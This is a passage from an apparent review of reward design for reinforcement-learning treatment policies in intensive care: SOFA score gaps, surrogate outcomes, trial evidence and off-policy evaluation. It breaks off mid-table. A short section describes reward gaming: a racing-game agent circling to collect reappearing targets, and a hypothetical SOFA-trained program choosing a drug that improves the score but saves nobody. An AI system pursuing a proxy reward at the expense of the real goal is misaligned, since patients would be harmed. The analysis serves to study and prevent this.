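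The method of filling gaps also determines which decision gets the credit or blame. Suppose doctors leave a patient's low blood pressure untreated in window 3, and this damages the kidneys. Blood tests in windows 1 and 7 show creatinine values of 1.0 and 2.2 mg/dl. The table compares the true kidney score with two common ways of filling the gap. Each decision receives the reward for the change in score between its window and the next.

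| Four-hour window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Decisions that receive the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Last value carried forward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Straight line between the two tests | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 5 |

Carrying the last value forward moves the whole penalty to window 6. By then, the doctors may have corrected the blood pressure, and the immediate penalty would fall on that correction. The Bellman equation can partly fix this by passing later penalties back to earlier decisions, but only if the data from windows 4 to 6 include some sign of the damage, such as low urine output. Otherwise the program cannot distinguish this patient from one with healthy kidneys.

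Filling the gap with a straight line assigns half of the penalty to the decision in window 1, two windows before the mistake. The Bellman equation cannot correct this error because it passes rewards back to earlier decisions, never forward to later ones. The filled-in values also give the program information from a test that the doctors had not yet done. Huang and colleagues fill some gaps this way. They fill others with values from similar patients, so a change in one measurement can alter the estimate of another that nobody repeated. Lambden and colleagues accept the average of the values before and after a gap, but only for a single missing day and in a trial, where nobody has to decide on treatment from the filled-in number.

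SOFA's standard rule of using the worst value in 24 hours delays credit for improvement. A deterioration counts as soon as staff measure it, but an improvement counts only when the worst value is more than a day old. If a patient receives norepinephrine in one four-hour window and the software looks back over 24 hours at every step, the drug counts in six windows. The score falls a day after the infusion, and the reward goes to whatever the doctors did just before the fall. Under Huang and colleagues' reward, the level term would subtract 2.3 instead of 0.38 for a patient whose score would otherwise be 5. They avoid this delay by averaging measurements within each window, but averaging smooths out short crises.

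The direction of the bias can also depend on whether a window's SOFA score includes the vasopressor dose given in that window. Raghu and colleagues define the action as the highest vasopressor dose in a four-hour window and summarize the patient's measurements over the same four hours. If the software includes that dose in the window's score, norepinephrine started in window 5 raises the score of window 5, and the penalty goes to the decision in window 4, when the patient received no drug. This reverses the bias in the norepinephrine example. Withholding the drug now looks harmful, and the last window of an infusion looks helpful because the score falls in the next one.

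*Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by defining one SOFA score before each decision and another after it. It measures success by the fall between the two scores, for four levels of fluid and vasopressor treatment. The score can still fall either because the patient's organs recovered or because the doctors reduced the dose.

Clinicians also decide when to take measurements based on their judgment of the patient's condition, as Wang, Kawano and colleagues note. Suppose two ventilated patients both have a PaO₂/FiO₂ that varies between 180 and 240 during the day. If staff test one patient six times, they will probably find a value below 200, which scores 3 points. If they test the other once, they may well find a value above 200, which scores 2. Because the score uses the worst value, more testing can raise it even when the patients'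 lungs are equally impaired. Patients on vasopressors are likely to have more tests, so the program may associate the drug with organ failure that doctors missed in other patients because they tested them less often.

A missing value can also be informative. A doctor who thinks a patient's liver is healthy has little reason to measure bilirubin. If the software assumes a normal value when there is no test, the score rises as soon as someone tests and finds a problem that was already there. Lambden and colleagues warn that when the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself, it may be impossible to fill the gap without bias. In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues warn more generally that recording and preprocessing errors can make the reward inaccurate, which can cause the program to learn the wrong lessons.

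### Low doses for the sickest patients

Several research groups have trained policies that recommend little treatment for the patients with the highest SOFA scores. Raghu and colleagues' policy used vasopressors sparingly, as the doctors did, for patients with scores up to 15. The doctors gave much more to patients with scores above 15, but the policy did not. Riachi and colleagues describe the result as lower doses of both vasopressors and fluids for severely ill patients. Raghu and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of patients with such high scores and advise against relying on the policy for these patients.

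In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained policies on 19,275 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, using only a terminal reward. These policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. A SOFA reward, which penalizes vasopressors, is therefore not necessary for this pattern, although it could strengthen it.

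According to Gottesman and colleagues, the pattern arises because doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The program learns that high doses often precede death, but it has almost no records of similar patients who received nothing, so it estimates that giving nothing is better. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) describes a related failure in GYMIC, a sepsis simulator trained on MIMIC data. Some treatments appeared only a few times in the data, always with good outcomes, so in the simulator they guarantee recovery.

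This explanation combines scarce data with the link between severity and dose. The link appears in data from Huang and colleagues, who plotted mortality against the difference between the doctors' doses and a policy of giving nothing. That difference is the doctors' dose itself, and mortality rose with it.

SOFA's scoring rules make untreated patients even rarer at high scores, because vasopressors add points. A patient whose other organs add up to 13 points scores 14 with low blood pressure and no vasopressor, but 17 on norepinephrine above 0.1 µg/kg/min. Only the treated patient falls into Raghu and colleagues' group with scores above 15, so untreated patients are rare there partly by definition. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) found that clinicians gave vasopressors more regularly as SOFA rose, but not necessarily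 more often when blood pressure was lower. Some of that association with SOFA must exist because the drugs raise the score.

Huang and colleagues kept the SOFA reward but added a penalty for recommending doses that differ from what the doctors gave one step earlier, which also discourages sudden changes. The recommended doses then rose with the score. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2018 study that used a similar reward and also held the policy close to the doctors' choices. These results fit the scarce-data explanation, since staying close to the doctors' choices keeps the program away from untried doses. But a strong enough penalty would also override a bad reward. Huang and colleagues say their algorithm has the low-dose problem without the penalty, but they report results only with it.

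The size of the SOFA penalty suggests it plays a minor role among the sickest patients. If stopping norepinephrine lowers the circulation score from 4 points to 1, Raghu and colleagues' reward rises by 0.375, equivalent to a 1.25-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. Under Huang and colleagues' reward, the gain is 0.6 at any score, but only patients near the cutoff also gain much at later steps. If this reward caused the low doses, they should be most noticeable around a score of 6 or 7. However, Huang and colleagues' formula has no terminal reward, so there is no penalty for death to offset even a small gain.

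Giving fluid adds no SOFA points, so the score is an even less likely cause of the low fluid doses. Scarce data and the link between severity and dose are better-supported explanations because they can account for low doses of both treatments, while the vasopressor penalty can account only for low vasopressor doses. The reward is at most a contributing cause of those.

None of these studies separates the causes by experiment. Gottesman and colleagues ran such a test for another odd result, in which a program that could only decide when to put patients on a ventilator did so noticeably more often than doctors. The overuse disappeared when the researchers let the program choose fluids and vasopressors as well, so the narrow choice of treatments had caused it. They offer reasoning for the low doses but no comparable test.

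*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* comes closest to a systematic check of a program's vasopressor recommendations. The pattern it investigated also appeared in patients whose records were not used in training, which is evidence against overfitting. The researchers varied how they sampled the records, switched to another learning algorithm and tried two ways of combining several trained networks, but they did not vary the reward. Testing the reward's effect would require training the same program on the same patients twice, once with the full SOFA score and once without the points for vasopressors.

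## When a better score does not mean better survival

Leaving out the points for vasopressors would stop a program from changing its reward through the dose alone. Even then, a program trained to lower SOFA would save lives only if treatments that lower the score also prevent deaths. Most of the evidence behind these rewards supports only the weaker claim that patients with higher scores die more often, which makes SOFA a predictor of death. To be a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to the patient, it must also respond to treatment in the same way as survival does.

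Suppose 200 patients have sepsis. In 100 of them the infection is under control, the average SOFA score is 4, and 10% die. In the other 100 the infection is not under control, the average score is 10, and 50% die. The infection causes both the organ failure and the deaths, so the score predicts death well. Drug A lowers every patient's SOFA score by 2 by improving some of the measurements in it, but does not treat the infection. Drug B controls the infection in 50 patients in the second group, who then do as well as the first group.

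| Treatment | Average SOFA | Deaths among 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 7 | 60 |
| Drug A | 5 | 60 |
| Drug B | 5.5 | 40 |

A program rewarded only for lowering SOFA would choose drug A, which saves nobody. Among untreated patients, each extra SOFA point is associated with almost 7 more deaths per 100 patients, so anyone relying on that association would expect drug A to prevent about 27 deaths. The score would still predict death among patients who take the drug, because the sicker half would have the higher scores.

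A terminal reward can correct this choice. Under Raghu and colleagues' weights, the 20 lives that drug B saves add an average of 3 points per patient to the reward, while drug A's half-point SOFA advantage adds only 0.06. But researchers add a severity score because survival is hard to learn from, so the score has the most influence where the records contain the least information about survival.

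Riachi and colleagues describe the same mistake in a racing game. The designers wanted a program to win the race but rewarded it for hitting targets along the track, and it learned to circle one spot where the targets kept reappearing. In medicine the mistake is harder to see, because there is no finish line to reveal that a program is earning rewards without helping the patient. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, calls most intermediate rewards ad hoc and observes that researchers typically don't check whether maximizing them is a reasonable clinical goal.

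### Evidence from randomized trials

Randomized trials can test SOFA as a surrogate for mortality because they assign treatment at random. In *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*, De Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017) collected 87 intensive care trials that reported both SOFA and mortality. For each trial, they calculated how much the treatment changed SOFA, in standard deviations, and how much it changed the odds of death. They fitted a line relating the two effects across trials. If SOFA is a good surrogate, treatments that change the score more should also change mortality more.

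| SOFA measure | Trials | Slope | P value | Variation in mortality effects explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 87 | 0.49 | 0.006 | 9% |
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 3% |
| Change from the starting score | 25 | 0.70 | 0.004 | 32% |
| – to the score on a fixed day | 18 | 0.74 | 0.015 | 35% |
| – to the highest score | 7 | 0.54 | 0.458 | 9% |
| Highest score | 9 | 1.03 | 0.406 | 36% |

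Treatment effects on the change in SOFA tracked effects on mortality, but effects on the SOFA score on a fixed day mostly did not. More than twice as many trials reported the fixed-day score, and its link to mortality was even weaker in the larger and better trials. Differences in the groups' starting scores do not seem to explain this, because adjusting for them did not strengthen the link.

The result for change in SOFA is the best evidence in favor of these rewards. Over a whole stay, the change term rewards the fall from the first score to the last, which is almost the same quantity that did well in the trials. Small trials produce a lot of random scatter, which may partly explain why the explained share was only 32%. De Grooth and colleagues found no inconsistency among the 25 trials beyond what chance would produce, but with so few trials they could easily have missed some.

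A reward term based on the level of the score has less support. Its sum over a stay resembles the average score, which only three trials reported, too few for de Grooth and colleagues to analyze. The poor result for fixed-day scores also doesn't show whether a level term would work, because a program compares treatments for patients in the same state, who start from the same score.

The fixed-day score predicts death at least as well as the change in score does, but it was much worse at reflecting how treatments affect mortality. De Grooth and colleagues list how well each measure predicts death in ordinary patient records. If one patient who died and one who survived are picked at random, the fixed-day score is worse for the patient who died 73 to 85% of the time. For the change in score, the only such study found 76% on the second day and 62% on the third.

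The slope also gives a rough value for a SOFA point. De Grooth and colleagues describe it as an effect per standard deviation, and the standard deviation of the change in SOFA was 2.64 points, so one point would raise the odds of death by a factor of about 1.3. They also say that each point doubles the odds, which appears to be a mistake. At the trials' median mortality of 28%, lowering SOFA by one more point would correspond to a mortality of about 23%. On Raghu and colleagues' scale, a difference of 5 percentage points is worth 1.5, twelve times their weight of 0.125. These are changes over days in groups of patients, so the figure can't be used directly in a four-hour reward, but it suggests that the original weight was set cautiously.

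The trials tested very different treatments, and a relationship that holds on average can fail for a particular treatment. Only four of the 87 trials concerned ventilation, so the findings hardly apply to programs that choose ventilator settings. De Grooth and colleagues warn against inferring too much about mortality from SOFA and recommend that trials always report both.

Later work has mostly returned to prediction. *The early change of SOFA score as a prognostic marker* found in two groups of patients that a fall of at least 25% in SOFA score was the earliest change to predict survival at 28 days. This helps doctors judge how a patient is doing, but it does not show that a treatment chosen to produce such a fall would improve the patient's chances of survival.

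One trial used SOFA much as a reinforcement-learning program would. *Effect of Levocarnitine vs Placebo as an Adjunctive Treatment for Septic Shock* (Jones, Puskarich and colleagues, 2018) compared three doses of levocarnitine, a compound involved in fat metabolism, with a placebo. The first 40 patients had an equal chance of each treatment. After every 12 further patients, the researchers gave new patients a higher chance of receiving whichever dose seemed most likely to give the greatest improvement in SOFA after 48 hours, while keeping about a third of patients on placebo.

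| Treatment | Patients | Average change in SOFA | Mortality at 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 75 | −1.80 | 45.9% |
| 6 g | 35 | −0.34 | 58.8% |
| 12 g | 34 | −1.68 | 50.0% |
| 18 g | 105 | −2.15 | 43.3% |

The four treatments rank in the same order by SOFA as by mortality. This is encouraging, but the differences could be due to chance, and the patients on 18 g had the lowest APACHE II scores at the start. The probability that 18 g lowered SOFA more than placebo was 78%, below the 90% that Jones and colleagues had required in advance.

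They also did not rely on SOFA alone. To count as a success, a dose needed at least a 30% predicted chance of reducing deaths in a later trial of 2,000 patients. When planning the trial, they assumed that a one-point effect on SOFA corresponds to a 6-percentage-point difference in mortality, which is close to the value calculated above.

### Trials in which physiology and survival diverged

In septic shock, the body produces too much nitric oxide, which widens the blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. The drug 546C88 blocks the enzymes that make nitric oxide. An early study, *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor*, reported that the drug affected circulation without causing substantial harm.

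*Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88* (2004) then tested the drug against placebo in 797 patients at 124 intensive care units. Doctors adjusted the dose to keep mean arterial pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg while trying to withdraw other vasopressors. The researchers stopped the trial early. By day 28, 59% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 49% on placebo.

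A program rewarded for improving blood pressure or SOFA could have learned to recommend 546C88. If a patient needs more than 0.1 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine and 546C88 replaces it, the circulation score can fall from 4 to 0, because SOFA does not count 546C88 or angiotensin II. Huang and colleagues' reward function would add 0.8 for that change and has no terminal reward to penalize the extra deaths. Under Raghu and colleagues' weights, the change would add 0.5, but the extra deaths would subtract about 3 on average. Their program would therefore not recommend the drug if it estimated the effect on survival correctly, but detecting that effect took a trial of almost 800 randomly assigned patients.

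The causes of death suggest why the score could mislead. More patients died of heart and circulation problems on 546C88 than on placebo, and fewer died of multiple organ failure, which is what SOFA describes. Side effects included heart failure and a lower cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute. SOFA has no item for cardiac output, so a patient with a failing heart but adequate blood pressure can score 0 for circulation until other organs suffer. Some patients who died of heart failure might otherwise have died of organ failure later, so the lower number of deaths from multiple organ failure does not prove that the drug protected any organs.

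In the ventilation trial of the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, smaller breaths made some blood measurements worse but improved survival. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe inflammation that fills the lungs with fluid. Doctors used to give these patients large breaths of 10 to 15 ml per kg of body weight. Ufberg writes in *Ventilator Use in Acute Lung Injury and Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* that the aim was to bring carbon dioxide and pH in the blood back to normal. Smaller breaths stretch the lungs less, but they leave more carbon dioxide in the blood and make it more acidic.

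*Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000) compared starting volumes of 6 and 12 ml/kg in 861 patients. Mortality was 31.0% with the smaller breaths and 39.8% with the larger ones. Patients given smaller breaths also averaged 12 of the first 28 days off the ventilator, compared with 10 for those given larger breaths.

A program rewarded for normal carbon dioxide or pH over the next few hours would have learned to give the large breaths. SOFA measures neither, but pH is one of the nine items in DeepVent's APACHE II reward. If a patient's pH falls from 7.40 to 7.30, the score rises by 2 points, a penalty of 2/44, or 0.045. At the first decision, an 8.8-percentage-point gain in survival is worth only 0.0013 after DeepVent's discounting. Even if only one patient in ten had that fall in pH, the average penalty would be more than three times the reward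 for better survival. DeepVent recommended small breaths anyway, probably because its training kept it close to the doctors' choices.

Ufberg reports that patients in the trial who were given smaller breaths had fewer days with failure of organs other than the lungs. A score that covered those organs for several weeks would have favored the better treatment, while blood gases in the first hours favored the worse one. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against short horizons than against organ scores themselves.

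Better oxygenation can also come without any proven gain in survival. Kacmarek (2016) compared the ARDS Network's protocol with an "open lung" approach, which uses high pressure to reopen collapsed parts of the lung and then adjusts PEEP. PaO₂/FiO₂ and driving pressure were both better with the open lung approach at 24, 48 and 72 hours. Kacmarek reported no harm to survival in this pilot trial but claimed no benefit, and called for a larger trial. A program rewarded for SOFA's lung score, or for driving pressure as in Yu and colleagues' ventilation study, would have received a higher reward for the open lung approach on the first day.

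### Equal points for unequal risks

SOFA gives each organ up to 4 points and counts a point equally for every organ. Pölkki, Pekkarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality*, tested this assumption in 63,756 patients from all 26 general intensive care units in Finland. They counted an organ as failing if it scored 3 or 4 points in the first 24 hours. The odds ratios in the table show how much each organ's failure multiplies the odds of death, after adjustment for age, sex and the other failing organs.

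| Failing organ | Hospital mortality | Odds ratio, death in hospital | Odds ratio, death within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 40.1% | 4.24 | 4.27 |
| Clotting | 34.8% | 4.04 | 3.24 |
| Kidneys | 34.6% | 4.93 | 3.81 |
| Nervous system | 26.9% | 5.00 | 4.13 |
| Lungs | 22.5% | 2.41 | 1.71 |
| Circulation | 14.9% | 1.57 | 1.05 |

Circulatory failure had by far the weakest association with death. Among patients with a total below 9, those with circulatory failure died no more often than those with no failing organ. This is the part of the score that vasopressors change directly, so a sepsis program has the most control over the points that are least related to survival. Under Raghu and colleagues' formula, stopping norepinephrine can still earn as much reward as getting failing kidneys to recover.

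The exact ratios depend on the patients. Almost a quarter of the Finnish patients had undergone cardiovascular surgery. Vasopressors are common after such surgery, and only about 3% of these patients died. In contrast, an international study from 1999 found that circulation contributed more to poor outcomes than any other organ system. Pölkki and colleagues also assumed a normal liver score for the 39% of admissions without a bilirubin test. But their main finding, that circulation carried a lower risk than other organ systems, agrees with a later study of 2,796 patients with sepsis.

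Patients with the same total can therefore have very different prospects. For example, a patient with 4 points for circulation and 3 for the lungs has a SOFA score of 7, as does a patient with 4 for the kidneys and 3 for clotting. In the Finnish data, hospital mortality was 25 to 45% among patients with circulatory failure and one other failing organ. It was above 50% for every other pair of failing organs except the lungs and nervous system, where it was 40%.

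The total score can also stay the same while one organ improves and another worsens. If a patient's circulation score falls from 4 to 1 as the kidney score rises from 0 to 3, the change term is 0, although the Finnish figures suggest that the patient is in more danger. Weighting each organ by its odds ratio would make the total a better predictor of death but not necessarily a better surrogate for survival, because the odds ratios also describe which patients die, not whether lowering the score through treatment helps them survive.

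Chronic disease adds points unrelated to the current illness. A patient whose creatinine has been 3.6 mg/dl for years arrives with 3 kidney points, and one whose cirrhosis keeps bilirubin at 2.5 mg/dl arrives with 2 liver points. A change term ignores such points as long as they stay constant, but a level term counts them at every step. Suppose two patients both have 4 points from an acute infection, and the second also has the 3 chronic kidney points. Huang and colleagues' level term gives the first patient a reward of 0.24 per step and the second −0.19, although treatment can do little about the chronic points.

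Chronic disease can also hide new damage. Once creatinine is above 5.0 mg/dl, the kidney score is at its maximum, so further deterioration adds no penalty. Of the 250 patients in the levocarnitine trial, 22 had end-stage kidney disease, and their kidney scores probably could not change much in either direction.

### Harm after the last score

In the Finnish study, 5.3% of patients died in intensive care, 10.7% before leaving hospital and 21.6% within 12 months. About three quarters of the deaths in the first year therefore happened after patients had left intensive care, when scoring has usually stopped.

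*Liberal or Conservative Oxygen Therapy* (Barrot, 2020) shows how late a difference in mortality can appear. It compared a low target for arterial oxygen pressure, 55 to 70 mmHg, with a higher one in patients with ARDS. At day 28, mortality was 34.3% with the low target and 26.5% with the higher one, a difference that could have been due to chance. By day 90, it was 44.4% and 30.4%, and the confidence interval for the difference, 0.7 to 27.2 percentage points, no longer included zero. A reward for higher oxygen would have favored the group with better survival. But a program weighing some early benefit of the low target against its effect on deaths would have missed much of that effect if it used three-day records like those of Raghu and colleagues.

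A terminal reward removes this problem only if it is based on survival over a long enough period. Raghu and colleagues reward survival of the intensive care stay, so a patient who dies on an ordinary ward a week later counts as a success. Nanayakkara's study, which counted 1,828 deaths among 18,472 patients, left out patients who died in hospital after leaving intensive care. In Finland, such deaths made up half of all hospital deaths. Nanayakkara also points out that sepsis survivors face readmission and a shorter life expectancy, and that giving every survivor a reward of +1 ignores differences in their health.

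### Scores that stop at death or discharge

Patients who die have no later scores, and leaving them out can make the treatment with more deaths look better. Which treatment looks better can therefore depend on how researchers fill in the missing scores. Suppose ten patients receive treatment A and ten receive treatment B. In each group, four patients start with a SOFA score of 14 and six with a score of 6, for an average of 9.2. Under treatment A, the four sickest patients die and the others stay at 6. Under treatment B, everyone survives, the four sickest improve to 12, and the others stay at 6.

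| How the dead are scored | Average after treatment A | Average after treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Last score carried forward | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Maximum score of 24 | 13.2 | 8.4 |

If the researchers exclude patients who died, treatment A appears to lower the score by 3.2 points and treatment B by only 0.8. Discharge has the opposite effect. If the six healthier patients on treatment B go home, the average score among those still in intensive care rises to 12, although no patient has got worse.

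CITRIS-ALI tested vitamin C in patients with sepsis and lung injury. Lambden and colleagues report that mortality was lower with vitamin C, but the change in a modified SOFA score did not appear to differ between the groups. The score analysis excluded patients who died, which may have removed more of the worst scores from the placebo group and hidden a benefit of the treatment.

Molinnus, Beulertz and colleagues (2024), in *Observational study of missing SOFA score data frequency in RCTs*, re-examined the 87 trials that de Grooth and colleagues had analyzed. Only one explicitly reported a complete set of scores for the first four days. Nine trials described how they handled scores missing because of death. Three assigned a fixed value, three carried the last score forward and three excluded those patients.

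To show how large the error could be, Molinnus and colleagues recalculated the effect on mortality in eight trials using only patients with complete SOFA data. The estimated difference in mortality between the groups shifted by between −4.2 and +4.8 percentage points. For comparison, the difference in mortality in the ARDS Network trial was 8.8 percentage points.

These gaps also make the meta-regression harder to interpret. Excluding patients who died can make a harmful treatment look good on SOFA, which weakens the link between the score and mortality. If they are instead given 24 points, mortality becomes part of the score, which strengthens the link without showing that the score is a good surrogate. Most of the trials did not report how they handled deaths, so the effect of either practice on the 32% is unknown.

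A reinforcement-learning program adds up each patient's rewards instead of averaging the scores of everyone still in intensive care. But the change term requires a next score, and a patient who dies within four hours has none. If a patient has a SOFA score of 10 in one window and dies before the next, the intermediate reward doesn't include the final deterioration. Raghu and colleagues' terminal reward covers this case. Without one, the program is penalized for a slow decline before death but not for a sudden death.

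Patients who die early also contribute fewer steps to the training data. A patient with three recorded windows supplies two changes in SOFA, while one with all eighteen supplies seventeen, so a program that samples steps at random draws the second patient's changes more than eight times as often. In Nanayakkara's hourly data, only 0.07% of the recorded states were deaths, so when he trained a network to estimate the risk of death, he oversampled patients who had died. Without such a correction, a program trained on SOFA changes learns mostly from patients who lived long enough to be scored again.

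## How the choice of reward changes the learned policy, and how to test it

A flawed reward can harm patients only if it changes the treatment a program recommends. Researchers can test for such a change by training the same program on the same patients once with each reward. The few studies that have done so found that recommendations change with the reward. They provide less clear evidence about which reward is best, because most ways of judging a policy from old records also depend on a reward.

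### Experiments with different rewards

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained programs to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for 7,956 sepsis patients in the MIMIC-III database. They changed one design choice at a time and compared how often each program recommended each dose.

Lu and colleagues' baseline reward uses a network that predicts the risk of death within 30 days. The program earns a reward whenever the predicted risk falls from one hour to the next. Their alternative is a long-term reward that combines survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, and a constant, C, sets the balance between the two. They did not test a reward for step-by-step changes in SOFA, so their experiment shows how sensitive policies are to the reward in general.

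With the long-term reward, the programs recommended high fluid doses more often at every value of C. At C = 100, the program chose the highest fluid level 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the baseline program and 10% for the doctors.

The reward formula may explain part of this. As printed, it gives log(1 + (24 − final SOFA)/C) for a patient who survives a year and log(1 + the fraction of the year survived) for anyone else. With C = 100 and a final SOFA score of 4, the reward is log(1.2), or 0.18, for a one-year survivor and log(1.5), or 0.41, for a patient who dies after six months. Training on this formula would therefore favor the death over the survival. Lu and colleagues intended survival time to dominate at large values of C, so either the formula contains a misprint or the experiment did not test what they intended.

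Design choices other than the reward also changed the recommendations. The doctors gave no vasopressor in 84% of hours, and the baseline program recommended none in 40%. Removing past treatment from the patient's description reduced the program's 40% to zero. Changing the random numbers used to start the training also changed the vasopressor recommendations, although the resulting policies had similar estimated values. A difference between policies trained with two rewards is therefore little evidence that the reward matters, unless it is larger than the difference between repeated runs with the same reward.

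Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, compared seven rewards in 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III. Each reward is a weighted sum of changes in some of six measurements, including quick SOFA (a short bedside version of the score) and prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot). Yu and Huang set the weights with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the doctors' goals from their choices.

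| Measurements in the reward | Estimated total reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA, quick SOFA | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure, lactate | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| PaO₂, prothrombin time | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, blood pressure, lactate | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, PaO₂, prothrombin time | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, PaO₂, prothrombin time | 0.231 | 11.3% |
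| All six | 0.155 | 12.2% |
| Doctors' treatment | −0.029 | 14.5% |

On these figures, the policy learned from a reward based only on the two SOFA scores did no better than the doctors. Adding the scores to the best reward raised estimated mortality from 11.3% to 12.2%, but adding them to a reward based on blood pressure and lactate lowered it from 17.2% to 14.1%. The table therefore doesn't show whether SOFA helps in general.

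The mortality figures are also indirect. Yu and Huang first calculated Q-values for the treatments in the records, grouped them into ranges and calculated the mortality in each range. They then used this relationship to convert each policy's estimated total reward into a mortality figure. A patient with normal lactate tends to have both a high Q-value and a good chance of survival, whatever the treatment. The method assumes that a policy with a higher total reward would lower mortality as much as this relationship predicts, which is the surrogate assumption the comparison should test.

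The comparison also depends on which reward they used to calculate the totals. If they scored each policy with its own reward, the totals are on different scales, and if they scored every policy with the same reward, the policy trained on that reward had an advantage. The first and third rows don't fit a single falling curve either, since the row with the higher total reward also has the higher mortality, although the gap is within the margin of error.

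*Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning* (Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, 2023) compared two rewards using 20,496 intensive care stays. One program was trained with a reward based only on 90-day mortality. The other was trained with the same reward plus a penalty whenever mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg. For patients with low blood pressure, the second program recommended less fluid and more often chose large vasopressor doses. A SOFA reward, by contrast, penalizes starting norepinephrine.

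Drudi and colleagues report, with 95% confidence, a value of at least 88.64 for the policy with the blood-pressure penalty and at least 86.01 for the policy without it. They point out that the policy with the penalty did better despite the extra penalties, which suggests that its estimate includes them, and this would bias the comparison against it. However, these values are lower confidence limits, which also rise when an estimate becomes more precise, so the gap may not represent extra survivors.

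*medR* (2026) reported that a policy trained only on mortality earned the lowest total reward in both its sepsis and ventilation tasks, and agreed less often with the treatment that survivors had received. The paper attributes this to "superstitious learning", in which the program credits the wrong decisions because a strong patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite good treatment. This is a good argument for intermediate rewards, but a comparison of total rewards supports it only if the total excludes those rewards.

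*medR* also checks whether mortality falls as the sum of intermediate rewards rises, leaving out rewards that already include mortality. This avoids the flaw in *medDreamer*'s check, which counted survival in both the reward and the outcome. But *medR*'s check still tests only whether the reward predicts death, not whether treatments that increase the reward prevent it.

### Judging a policy by its own reward

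A program trained to lower SOFA will usually score well on a test that measures SOFA. In the earlier example of 200 patients, such a test would rank drug A, which saved nobody, above drug B, which saved 20 lives. Adding patients or improving the statistics would not correct this error, because the test would still measure SOFA instead of survival.

Adding survival to the reward only partly solves this. Under Raghu and colleagues' weights, if a policy's estimated total is 1.5 points higher than the doctors', that could mean 5 more survivors per 100 patients, or it could mean an extra 1 mmol/l fall in lactate in one step with no change in survival.

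Simulators can have the same problem. The reward in *MedGym* is based on SOFA, which the paper describes as more suitable for evaluating a series of treatments than an outcome measured only at the end. A high result therefore shows that an algorithm can lower simulated SOFA. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* bases its reward on SOFA and also selects much of the program's input by prioritizing measurements that correlate with the score. A measurement that matters for survival but correlates weakly with SOFA could be missing from both the reward and the input.

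### Three estimates from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* uses the records of patients who were treated differently to estimate how a policy would perform. The three methods common in this field can use any reward, so they estimate survival only if the researcher chooses survival as the reward.

*Importance sampling* uses the rewards recorded for real patients, but gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations. For every step, it divides the probability that the policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that the doctors would. It then multiplies these ratios together:

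weight = product over all steps of [policy's probability of the treatment given ÷ doctors' probability of it]

The estimate is the average, across patients, of total reward multiplied by this weight. If a policy always recommends exactly one action, a patient contributes to the estimate only if the doctors chose that action at every step. If they did so half the time at each of 18 steps, one patient in 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, would match at every step, so Raghu and colleagues' 17,898 patients would probably include no matches.

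*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias, and it does not increase the number of patients whose treatment matched the learned policy.

*Doubly robust* estimates start with a model's prediction of the total reward and use the recorded rewards to correct it. At each step, the calculation is

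value = predicted value of the state + ratio × (recorded reward + γ × value of the next step − predicted Q-value of the treatment given)

The ratio is the same as in importance sampling. If the model is accurate, the part in brackets is small and the estimate varies less. If the policy would never have chosen the recorded treatment, the ratio is zero and only the model's prediction remains.

*Fitted Q evaluation* relies entirely on a model. It trains a network with the Bellman equation, but replaces the best next action with the one the policy would choose:

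Q(s, a) = r + γ × Q(s′, the policy's action in s′)

The average Q-value at the first step is the estimate of the policy's value. No patient needs to have followed the policy throughout. However, the network must predict what happens after treatments that may be rare in the records, so the estimate can contain the same errors as the policy it is supposed to check. Kondrup and colleagues also used a network to evaluate DeepVent.

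Fang and colleagues show how much these methods' results can differ. They compared ten sepsis policies, including several that no doctor would follow, such as choosing doses at random or giving every patient the maximum. They took the idea of comparing against such simple policies from Luo and colleagues' position paper *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* (2024). A dynamic treatment regime is a treatment plan that adapts as the patient's condition changes. The table shows six of the ten policies, and higher values are better.

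| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' program | −3.51 | −3.08 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
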